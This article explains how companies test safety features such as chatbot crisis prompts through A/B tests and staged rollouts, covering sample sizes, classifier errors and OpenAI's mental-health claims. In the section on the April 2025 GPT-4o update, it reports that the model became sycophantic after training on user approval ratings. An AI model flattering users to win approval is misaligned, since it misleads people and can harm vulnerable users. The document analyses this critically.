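# Evaluating safety features that platforms roll out silently through staged experiments

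## How do companies test a safety feature on live users?

Companies that run social networks, streaming services and AI chatbots rarely release a change to everyone at once. They give it to a small share of users, compare those users with others who still have the old version, and widen the release in steps if nothing goes wrong. The comparison is called an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns users to one of the two versions. The gradual widening is called a staged rollout. *A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 141 studies and found that most A/B tests concern algorithms, visual elements or workflows. Companies can use the same methods for safety features, which are product changes meant to reduce harm to users or others, such as a crisis referral, a parental alert or an age-based restriction.

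AI companies work this way too. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, which sells A/B testing software and already had OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI credited the platform with a central role in how it shipped products (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). Crouse reported that OpenAI paid entirely in stock (*OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B*, 2025). The purchase is good evidence about how OpenAI develops products in general, but it is no evidence that OpenAI ran a randomised test of any particular safety feature.

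A hypothetical chatbot company wants to show a short prompt with a helpline number when a user's messages suggest suicidal thoughts. A classifier (a model that sorts messages into categories) scores each conversation, and if the score passes a threshold, a box appears next to the chatbot's reply. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has a similar banner. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a detection system separate from the Claude model triggers the banner, which then can't appear again for about two hours.

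Engineers at Uber, LinkedIn, Spotify and Meta have publicly described how they test and release changes, and OpenAI has done the same for updates to ChatGPT's models. A crisis prompt would probably go through the process that these accounts together describe.

### Before any user sees it

Testing starts offline. Engineers run the classifier on stored or synthetic conversations for which they already know the right answer, and count how many crises it misses and how many harmless messages it flags. They test the chatbot's replies in a similar way. In a post on user well-being, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model in late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk and in 86% of longer simulated conversations. Such scores depend heavily on which conversations the testers choose. These tests also left out the system prompt, the standing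 instructions that the model receives before every conversation on Claude's website, so they measure the model's underlying tendencies. The post gives no figures on how well the classifier and the banner work.

Next, employees try the feature. Engineers limit it to them with a feature flag, a remote switch that turns a block of code on or off for chosen accounts. At Uber, the code for a new feature was already in the product, and the flag's value determined whether a given user got it (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019, *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*). Engineers can later use the same switch to open the feature to 1% of the public, or to shut it off for everyone if something breaks, without releasing a new version of the app.

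Internal experts spend a good deal of time talking with each new model before launch, a step that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls "vibe checks". Employees testing the crisis prompt would notice a dead link or cold wording, but their reactions are a poor guide to those of somebody at real risk.

The classifier then runs on live conversations without acting on what it finds, which engineers call shadow mode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes shadow mode, where the new system only logs what it would have done while the old one stays in control, from A/B testing, where the new system acts on a fraction of real users. For the crisis prompt, the log would record "would have shown the box" and the user would see nothing. The company learns how often the prompt would appear in real traffic, which it cannot learn from synthetic conversations.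 Reviewers can also estimate the share of false alarms by reading a sample of the flagged conversations. Missed crises are harder to count because reviewers would have to search the far larger set of conversations that the classifier did not flag. The log also cannot show whether the prompt helps, since nobody has seen it yet.

### The first 1%

The software then turns the flag on for a random 1% of users. A common method is to assign groups using a hash function. This formula turns each user's ID into a number unrelated to the person's age, country or habits, and that number determines the user's group. Users who get the prompt form the treatment group, and users who keep the old version for comparison form the control group. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things the company has never measured, such as the share of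 users in therapy.

Analysts look for the average treatment effect, which *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) defines as the average difference in the chosen metric between the two groups. If 6% of flagged users in the treatment group open a helpline page within a day, and 2% of those in the control group do, the estimated effect is four percentage points. This comparison works only if the classifier keeps running in log-only mode for the control group, so that analysts can compare flagged users in both groups. Otherwise they would have to average over all users, nearly all of whom never trigger the prompt, and the estimated effect would be close to zero.

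Zhao and colleagues give an example schedule for such a release:

| Day | Treatment group | Control group | Outside the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Users outside the experiment also have the old version, but the analysis ignores their data so that the two groups stay equal in size. A sequential test, a statistical test that allows repeated looks at incoming data, compares the groups throughout. An ordinary test would produce too many false alarms if analysts checked it every hour. If the sequential test detects a significant worsening, the developers receive an alert, and they or the system can turn the feature off.

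Zhao and colleagues write that a staged rollout shows whether a feature is causing a regression, meaning that something has stopped working as intended, while a standard A/B test shows whether the feature is successful. A crisis prompt that helps no one could therefore pass all five days of the rollout.

Small early stages also give imprecise measurements. In *SQR*, an account of experimentation at LinkedIn, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) note that when all traffic is in the experiment and a share *q* of it gets the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)). This is 4 at *q* = 0.5 and about 101 at *q* = 0.01, so the margin of error is roughly five times as wide at 1% as at 50%. LinkedIn therefore used the early steps to guard against disasters and measured a feature's effect at 50%, where it advised teams to stay for at least a week.

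A safety feature is also hard to test because it affects few people. If a chatbot has ten million weekly users and one in a thousand triggers the crisis prompt in a given week, a 1% release shows the prompt to about a hundred people that week, which is enough to find a broken link.

LinkedIn's rule for widening a release allowed for rare effects to some extent. The company computed a risk score,

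*R*(*q*) = |δ| × *g*(*r*) × *h*(*q*),

where δ is the relative change in a metric among affected users, *r* is the share of traffic that the feature affects and *q* is the share of users who would get it next. The functions *g* and *h* set a floor under *r* and *q*, so that severe damage to a very small group still produces a high score. If the score was probably below a limit that the metric's owners had set, the algorithm recommended the next step. But if seven days passed and the data supported neither "safe" nor "too risky", it assumed no effect and recommended widening anyway. For a new font colour that default is sensible. For a feature that a hundred people have seen, day seven may well arrive with almost no information, and the default then turns a lack of evidence into a reason to proceed.

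### Metrics, and who makes the decision

Before the test starts, somebody has to choose what counts as a good result. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify does this. Spotify separates success metrics, which the team hopes to improve, from guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set margin. Only one success metric has to improve significantly, but every guardrail metric has to pass. Spotify also watches all metrics for significant deterioration and checks the experiment itself, for instance by testing whether the two groups are the intended sizes.

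The guardrail test requires more than finding no statistically significant harm. Let δ be the average treatment effect on a metric where higher is better, and let the margin *m* be the smallest drop that would be unacceptable. The test starts by assuming that δ ≤ −*m*, and the guardrail passes only if the data rule this out. An experiment too small or noisy to do so fails, even if it finds no sign of harm. For the crisis prompt, the success metric might be the share of flagged users who open a helpline page, and one guardrail might be the share who continue the conversation after the box appears. Choosing *m* then requires a judgment that no statistical method can make about how many people the prompt may drive away for each one who finds a helpline.

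Companies can also treat safety as a guardrail while judging success by a commercial metric. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automated prompt-writing, reports A/B tests of different system prompts for a mental health chatbot. The metric for choosing a winner was whether users came back the next day. A separate pipeline checked the chatbot's messages for safety violations and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In the winning versions, safety violations stayed at or below 0.04% of messages, and sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%. Those figures are reassuring, but they don't show whether the users who came back more often were any better off.

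Companies also run automatic checks that are more basic than product metrics. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the health checker that every change to Meta's code or configuration must pass. The checker monitors crashes, error rates and processor load on the machines that have received a change, often comparing them with a matched set of unchanged machines. A failure usually triggers a rollback to the previous version. A crisis classifier that missed nine out of ten crises could pass all the default checks if it ran quickly and never crashed.

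Company employees decide whether to launch a feature. At LinkedIn, engineers and product managers carried out most steps of a release. Meta has since built an AI agent to help staff retrieve and diagnose experiment results, but Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) say in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that experimenters still make the launch decision. Polonioli and colleagues observe that company A/B tests rarely undergo ethics review, which contributes to disputes over consent and disclosure.

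OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed how much those people's judgement matters. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. According to a summary of New York Times reporting by The Decoder, a technology news site, the version won its A/B tests because users returned more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned against release. OpenAI launched it, found within days that it was markedly sycophantic, and withdrew it. The company later called the launch "the wrong call" and conceded that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to detect the problem. Comparing users with a random control group could not reveal the sycophancy because no metric in the test measured it.

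### Full release and the holdback group

If the crisis prompt passes at 50%, the company turns it on for everyone, sometimes pausing at around 75% to check that its servers can handle the load. Once everyone has the prompt, there is no control group left for studying effects that take months to appear or that fade as users learn to dismiss it.

A company can keep measuring a feature's effect after general release by withholding it from a small random group, called a holdback. LinkedIn held back around 5% of users, usually for more than a month, and Xu and colleagues recommended this only for teams with a clear question, such as whether an early effect would last. Statsig's documentation page *Holdouts* suggests 1% to 2% and describes a somewhat different use, in which analysts withhold a whole set of new features from one group to measure their combined effect over months. That kind of holdback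 cannot isolate the effect of the crisis prompt.

A holdback is also uncomfortable for a safety feature, because it withholds, for example, a helpline prompt from some people in crisis after the company has decided the prompt is worth having. A company may decline to do this for decent reasons, but it then loses its best way to learn whether the feature works in the long run.

### Releases without a random control group

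Not every staged rollout contains an experiment. A company might launch the crisis prompt in Ireland in March and in the rest of Europe in June, or give it to free accounts before paid ones. This limits the damage from a bad release as well as a random 1% rollout. But Irish and German users differ in language, health services and the news they read that month, and any of these could affect the metrics. Comparing Ireland before and after the launch has a similar weakness, since exam season or a celebrity's death could change how many people write about suicide.

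The effect of a feature is even harder to measure when a company releases it by account type. If every teenage account gets the feature and no adult account does, as with a product such as ChatGPT for Teens, there are no teenagers without it to compare against. KL and colleagues make the equivalent point about software health, that a check comparing changed machines with a control group is meaningless in a phase without one.

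A company can easily combine the two designs. For example, it can start in Ireland and choose at random which half of Irish users gets the prompt, which gives a sound estimate of the effect in Ireland. That estimate may not hold elsewhere, and Zhao and colleagues warn against testing in a couple of cities and then releasing everywhere. A company that says only that it rolled a feature out gradually leaves out the most important detail for judging the evidence, which is how it chose who got the feature first.

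### Where behaviour can change, and when a change is silent

The box on the screen is only one of several places where the company could alter how its chatbot handles a crisis.

| Place | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Model | New training makes the chatbot readier to mention a helpline in its own words |
| System prompt | A new instruction tells the model to ask whether the user is safe |
| Classifier | A higher threshold means that fewer people see the box |
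| Router | Software sends flagged messages to a more cautious model, as ChatGPT's safety router does with some sensitive conversations |
| Interface | The box becomes smaller, or stays hidden for longer after a user has seen it |

These changes differ in speed and visibility. To undo its sycophantic update, OpenAI first edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the older model. Users didn't have to install anything for either step.

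*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) sorts changes to deployed AI systems into three layers: the model; the system, which includes system prompts, classifiers and routers; and the surface, which covers matters such as differences between a company's chatbot and the version it sells to developers. It calls an update silent if it materially changes how a deployed system behaves towards users and the provider has not publicly disclosed it. An undisclosed change to a safety classifier therefore counts even if the model stays the same. To score companies, it uses a more exact test, under which a change is silent unless a disclosure ties it to a named version and an effective date. Of the nine AI providers examined, eight kept public release notes, but only two explicitly flagged safety-relevant changes in them.

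A silent rollout can mean that the company never announces the feature, so outsiders have to notice a change before they can ask about it. OpenAI, for example, did not proactively announce its April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle.

A company may also announce a feature but leave out the schedule, the eligible accounts or the results. Anthropic has publicly described its crisis banner, the classifier behind it and the organisation that supplies the helplines, but its post on well-being includes no dates for the stages of the release and no results from live use. A user who has never seen the banner cannot tell whether the classifier found nothing to flag or the banner had not yet reached their account. Staged rollouts make this worse because a feature that spreads over several weeks has no single effective date. During those weeks, two people with the same app and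 the same model name can get different treatment, so an accurate notice would have to include who had the feature and when.

### Three claims that need different evidence

When a company says "We have added crisis referrals to our chatbot," it can mean that the feature is active for its intended users. The evidence would be a record of which accounts had the feature flag on, and from what date. A launch announcement is weak evidence because the feature may be active for only 1% of users that day.

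It can also mean that the feature behaves as described. The box should appear when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, seldom appear otherwise, and list a helpline that answers in the user's country. Testers can check this by running conversations on the live product for which they already know the correct result. The test design matters because someone who triggered Claude's banner and tried again ten minutes later would see nothing the second time, and could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had switched it off.

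Most people will hear that the feature reduces harm. Supporting that claim requires comparing users who had the feature with similar users who did not, on an outcome close to the harm itself. Helpline clicks are easy to count, but they could triple while the number of people who hurt themselves stayed the same. This could happen if those who clicked would have sought help anyway, or if the people at greatest risk closed the helpline box and moved to a chatbot without one.

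## What does a company's own experiment prove about safety?

A company can decide at random which of its users get a safety feature and then follow both groups through its own logs. No outsider can do this at the scale of a product such as ChatGPT. But safety outcomes are hard to measure this way even when the company has all the data, because the people who matter most are few and the company has to identify them with software that can be wrong.

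### The estimate and its margin of error

Each user has two possible outcomes, *Y*(1) with the feature and *Y*(0) without it. The feature's effect on that user is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), which nobody ever observes, since each user gets only one version. The average treatment effect is the mean of this difference across the users studied. Because assignment is random, analysts can estimate it by subtracting one group's average from the other's:

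*d* = *m*₁ − *m*₀,

where *m*₁ is the average outcome in the treatment group and *m*₀ the average in the control group. A different random split of the same users would have given a slightly different *d*. Analysts express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval,

*d* ± 1.96 × √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₀²/*n*₀),

where *s*² is the variance of the outcome in a group and *n* is the number of users in it. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. An interval that includes zero means that the data are compatible with the feature doing nothing. The formula accounts only for chance, so a poor measure of safety can still have a very narrow interval.

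### Rare outcomes need very large groups

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent at around 0.15%. Suppose a company wants to know whether a feature lowers that share to 0.12%, a fall of one fifth. Before a test, analysts usually run a power analysis, which Polonioli and colleagues describe as a check on whether there are enough users to detect the effect in the time available. By convention, analysts accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Each group then needs roughly

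*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

users, where *p*₀ = 0.0015 and *p*₁ = 0.0012. That comes to about 235,000 per group.

In a test of that size, about 350 people in the control group and 280 in the treatment group would have such conversations, so the finding would depend on a difference of about 70 people. If the observed rates matched the true ones, the confidence interval would run from a fall of 6% to a fall of 34%. With 10,000 users per group, the interval would be too wide to be useful, running from a fall of 88% to a rise of 48%.

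OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so OpenAI could run the larger test on about 0.05% of them. Sample size becomes a problem again as the measured outcome gets closer to harm, because such outcomes are rarer. To detect a fall of one fifth in any rare outcome, each group needs about 353/*p*₀ users, where *p*₀ is the outcome's baseline rate. The last two rates in this table are illustrative.

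| Outcome | Share of users during the test | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 235,000 |
| Undesired reply in such a conversation, if one in twenty of these users gets one | 0.0075% | 4.7 million |
| Serious physical harm to one user in a million | 0.0001% | 353 million |

An experiment on serious physical harm would need over 700 million people, which is most of ChatGPT's users, so a smaller company could not run one.

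Running the test longer helps less than one might expect. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) warns that a large number of visitors can give false confidence, because differences between users obscure small effects. It also warns that the variance of some metrics stops falling after about two weeks.

Ordinary commercial tests have the same problem. According to *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024), companies test small changes to limit risk, so results are often statistically insignificant. The paper notes that analysing only the cases where the two versions produce different outputs can make the results more precise, but identifying all of those cases takes a lot of resources. The narrower analysis helps most when the excluded users would add noise, as with a metric like next-day return. It hardly helps with a rare event that only flagged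 users can experience. In the table's undesired-reply example, an analysis limited to users with signs of suicidal intent would need about 6,700 per group, and the company would still have to enrol about 4.5 million users to find them.

### When the classifier makes mistakes

These calculations assume that the company knows which users had the conversations in question, but in practice it uses a classifier to identify them. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations, and compares this to testing for a rare disease.

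Take a classifier that catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If the true prevalence is 0.15%, it flags

0.80 × 0.15% + 0.10% × 99.85% ≈ 0.220%

of users, and 45% of those flags are mistakes. Now suppose a feature halves the true prevalence to 0.075%. The classifier flags

0.80 × 0.075% + 0.10% × 99.925% ≈ 0.160%.

The company sees a fall of about 27% when the real fall was 50%, because the number of false alarms has barely changed. The classifier's errors also mean that detecting the fall from 0.15% to 0.12% takes about 567,000 users per group instead of 235,000.

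Analysts can correct for this if they know the error rates. The true prevalence is (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), where *q* is the share of users flagged, *s* the share of true cases caught and *f* the false alarm rate. But *f* is hard to estimate accurately when it is this small. If the analysts believed it was 0.05% when it was actually 0.1%, their corrected figures would show a fall of 35%, still well short of the true fall.

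Errors that are equal in both groups mostly make a real effect look smaller. Errors that the feature changes are more dangerous. A new model that talks more about feelings might set off more false alarms in a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. If that raised the false alarm rate in the treatment group from 0.1% to 0.15%, true cases could halve and the measured rate would fall by less than 5%. If the new model's wording instead halved the false alarm rate, the company would see a 23% improvement with no change in the number of people in crisis.

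### The update that users liked

A company can get the sample size and the classifier right and still measure the wrong outcome. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is unusually well documented, mostly by the company itself.

OpenAI's small A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update did well on them. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some expert testers worried more about tone and style. The company was also researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Despite some testers' unease, OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

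Those signals were less independent than they looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company had trained the model partly to win users' approval, then ran an A/B test that partly measured that approval. It could therefore expect a good result whether or not the model had become better for people.

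The length of the test mattered too. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first account of the episode, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery is pleasant on the first day, but if it makes someone more dependent or more reckless, that may take weeks, so a short test could miss it. A longer test would help, although some of the people worst affected may have stopped using the product by the time analysts look.

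An A/B test of a whole update also cannot show which part of it caused a problem. This update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode quotes OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, who pointed to a system message with unintended effects.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, which left almost no time to learn anything between stages. On Monday OpenAI was already restoring the older version.

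OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would:

- treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the deployment process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before launch;
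- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence may be the hardest to keep. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimated that OpenAI's process produced hundreds of signals to check before a release, and noted that models often seem odd during development. Presumably, most hunches about them don't lead to the discovery of a real problem.

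OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), which describes that model's safety testing, includes results from early A/B tests that did measure sycophancy. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users than with the latest GPT-4o. The offline score fell by a similar proportion, from 0.145 to 0.052. OpenAI called the live figures preliminary and gave no confidence intervals. They are still much better evidence than a thumbs-up rate, because they measure on live traffic the behaviour that the company had missed in April, and the reduction was large.

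### OpenAI's claims of October 2025

OpenAI made its best-known claims about ChatGPT and mental health on 27 October 2025, a few weeks after updating the default model. It said the model's replies now fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted 65% to 80% less often across several sensitive areas.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
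| Estimated fall in undesired replies in live use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Compliant replies in an automated test, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Compliant replies in the same test, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as clinicians rated them | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies that clinicians rated | 677 | 630 | 507 |

The Daily Aus reported that OpenAI had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so its prevalence estimates implied that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.2 million talked about suicide. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

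The percentages in the table are not interchangeable because they don't all use the same baseline. The live figures and the automated scores compare the October model with the version of GPT-5 from 15 August, while the clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o. The clinicians found smaller improvements, but the different baseline makes it hard to say why.

The automated scores also exaggerate what a typical user would notice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that language models checked the replies for content that the company's policies disallow. OpenAI built the test conversations around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally, and it says the error rates are not representative of average use. This selection gives the old model a low score by design, and almost any different model will look better on the test. OpenAI also uses the same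 detailed guides to desired behaviour to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly measures how well the model has learned those guides.

Using hard cases made sense because the easy ones no longer distinguish between models. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were each safe in all 2,000 replies to standard test prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In another of the paper's comparisons, even GPT-4o passed 895 of 900 on self-harm.

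The clinicians provide a check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. They agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called fair. But raters who approve most replies will often agree by chance. For example, two raters who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI did not publish the clinicians' approval rates, so 71% could be moderate agreement or not much more than chance.

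OpenAI did not describe a randomised comparison for any of these numbers. It measured the reductions in live use by comparing an earlier period or version with a later one, and Polonioli and colleagues note that a naive before-and-after analysis cannot test for causation. Around the same time, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, started sending some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.

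This weakness is probably tolerable for the narrow claim about replies. The model writes the replies, and it is hard to think of a change in users' moods between August and October that would by itself cut bad replies by 65%. A shift in which conversations the classifier picked up could account for some of the drop. The evidence that ChatGPT's replies came closer to OpenAI's guidelines is fairly good, but the same numbers are little help in working out how much each safeguard contributed.

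### A compliant reply or less harm?

All of these outcomes are properties of text that ChatGPT produced. OpenAI reported nothing about what happened to the people who read it.

The same words can affect different people differently. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores advice separately for how severe the potential harm is in general and how likely it is to harm the particular user, each on a scale of one to seven. Telling a victim of domestic violence to confront the abuser alone gets a seven for likelihood. Generic advice that ignores a vulnerable user's circumstances gets a four, even if it would be unremarkable for most people. A grader who sees only a policy and a conversation may not know whether the user is vulnerable.

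Even the prevalence figure is an ambiguous measure of harm. If the share of users who talk to ChatGPT about suicide fell from 0.15% to 0.12%, fewer people might be in danger, or people in danger might have found the new replies preachy and stopped mentioning suicide. An A/B test could therefore show a significant improvement even if both groups were equally suicidal.

A company can measure harm somewhat more directly by asking a random sample of both groups a week later how they are, or whether they contacted anyone. Such surveys have problems too, mainly that people in crisis may not answer.

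### What OpenAI has reported since

Sixteen days after the October claims, OpenAI published A/B test results on sensitive conversations. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares two new models with their predecessors in live use and warns that the measurements have "wide error bars" because undesired replies are rare and the tests were relatively small.

| Area | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
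|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Slight improvement, low confidence | Slight improvement, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | Worse, low confidence | Better, high confidence |
| Suicide and self-harm | No clear change, low confidence | Better, low confidence |

OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the result of only one of the six comparisons. Offline and live results also disagreed in places. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor in offline tests and slightly better in live ones. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than its predecessor offline and better in live use. OpenAI says the two methods measure different things, since the offline conversations are long, close to a worst case and seeded with bad replies from earlier models. That is plausible, and it means neither method can replace the other.

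Offline tests and live experiments continued to give conflicting results in 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI released in March, scored 0.895 on self-harm in offline tests, down from 0.923 for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) says the company saw no increase in undesirable self-harm replies during "online experimentation" and would investigate the disparity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, has nearly the same sentence, extended to mental health and emotional reliance, and still describes the investigation as a future step. Neither document gives the size of the live test, a rate or a confidence interval.

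Without those numbers, a finding of "no increase" is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a test had a million users in each group, and 75 people in the control group received an undesired reply about self-harm. The treatment group would need just over 100 such cases for the increase to be statistically significant, so the test would miss a real 25% increase more often than not.

Offline scores are also unstable. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.925 on self-harm in OpenAI's December 2025 results, 0.874 in March 2026 and 0.836 in May. OpenAI cautions that scores for older models come from their latest versions and may vary. Even so, the 0.089 drop under the same model name is about three times the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 that OpenAI reported as a regression in March.

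OpenAI has also tried a method that exposes no users to the new model. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it took de-identified conversations with an older model, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply and labelled the results automatically. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses these labels to estimate that about 0.056% of replies would potentially break OpenAI's harassment policy before other safeguards acted. Replaying old conversations makes it easy to study many rare cases, but the user cannot react to the new reply. When OpenAI checked the method on a model already in use, it found that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

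OpenAI's more recent claims of improvement rely on constructed cases. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports results from internal tests of scenarios designed to resemble high-risk situations. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When risk built up across separate conversations, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports gains on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in conversations with simulated users, and notes that the error rates do not represent average use.

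### Other ways a sound test can mislead

An A/B test assumes that the version one user gets doesn't affect other users. This assumption often fails on social networks. Suppose a feature halves the number of self-harm images that each user who has it shares. In a 50% test, half of each user's friends have the feature, so feeds in both groups contain about a quarter fewer of these images. Because both groups see the same number, the estimated effect on exposure is zero, although a full launch would halve exposure.

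Interference can also make a feature look more effective than it is. If a crisis prompt sends people to a helpline with too few counsellors, treated users may get help that would otherwise have gone to control users. Some of the measured benefit would then disappear once everyone had the prompt. Conversations with a chatbot are mostly private, so interference is probably a smaller problem for ChatGPT than for a social network.

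Companies also track many metrics and choose which to publish. If a feature does nothing and the company tests 20 independent metrics, the chance that at least one shows a significant change at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Correcting for this requires a list of everything the company measured. The company's analysts have that list, but readers who see only the one published metric need an auditor to get it.

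Even a company that honestly publishes its significant results will tend to overstate the effects. Experimenters call this the winner's curse, and *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (2021) reviews a study of how to estimate the bias. Suppose again that a feature lowers a rate from 0.15% to 0.12%, a 20% fall, but the company tests it on only 50,000 users per group. The observed fall would have to be at least about 30% to count as significant, so any significant improvement would exaggerate the true fall by at least half.

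An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a new style of crisis reply makes 95% of flagged users more likely to contact someone they trust, by 2 percentage points, and the other 5% less likely to, by 20 points. The average effect is a gain of 0.9 points, so the feature passes. Looking at subgroups helps only if the company can identify them and has enough data. To measure the effect on that 5% as precisely as the effect on everyone flagged, it would need about 20 times as many users. OpenAI split its GPT-5 sycophancy result into free and paid users, which is easy because the company knows who pays. We would learn more about safety if it split the result by whether users have a history of psychosis, but that would require very sensitive data that many users would reasonably not want OpenAI to hold.

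### Why these experiments are still worth having

Despite these faults, a randomised experiment inside the company is the best causal evidence anyone has about a safety feature at this scale. Other kinds of study can also suffer from interference, bad metrics and selective reporting, and they usually have to deal with differences between people who have a feature and people who don't. Random assignment removes that problem. The experiment also measures how people behave when they use the product for their own reasons, which differs from how testers behave when following a script.

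OpenAI's GPT-5.1 results are mostly inconclusive, but the company said so, and the results differed from what offline tests alone would have suggested. I would trust a company that publishes a wide interval more than one that publishes a large percentage with no comparison group.

 

OpenAI could also avoid much of the imprecision. A 1% holdback at ChatGPT's current size would contain about nine million people, nearly twice the 4.7 million per group needed to detect a one-fifth fall in undesired replies at the illustrative rate above. OpenAI could keep such a group for a month after a launch, specify the outcome in advance and have clinicians rate a sample of replies without knowing which version produced them. As with any holdback, some of those people would go without a feature that might help them.

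## What have internal experiments shown once they became public?

Social media companies have tested safety features on their users for years and published few of the results. Much of what outsiders know about these tests comes from lawsuits, where plaintiffs can demand internal documents through pretrial discovery. One large collection of this evidence is Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a 235-page brief for six school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. The plaintiffs chose every quotation in it, and most are fragments. Its numbers are probably accurate, since the companies have the originals and could easily expose a false one, but the context is often missing.

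Meta has made a similar complaint about other filings. JURIST's *NYT and WSJ* (2023) reports that Meta accused the states that sued it in 2023 of using "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents" and pointed to more than 30 tools it offers teenagers and parents.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok lists default limits among its safeguards, and it gives teenagers a default daily screen-time limit of 60 minutes. The limit is a prompt that they can dismiss. In TikTok's own test, teenagers' average use fell 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107.

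These figures became public by accident. Fourteen attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024, and the blacked-out text in Kentucky's complaint could still be copied and pasted. Kentucky Public Radio copied the text, and a judge then sealed the whole complaint. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reviewed all of the redacted passages for NPR in *States probed TikTok for years*.

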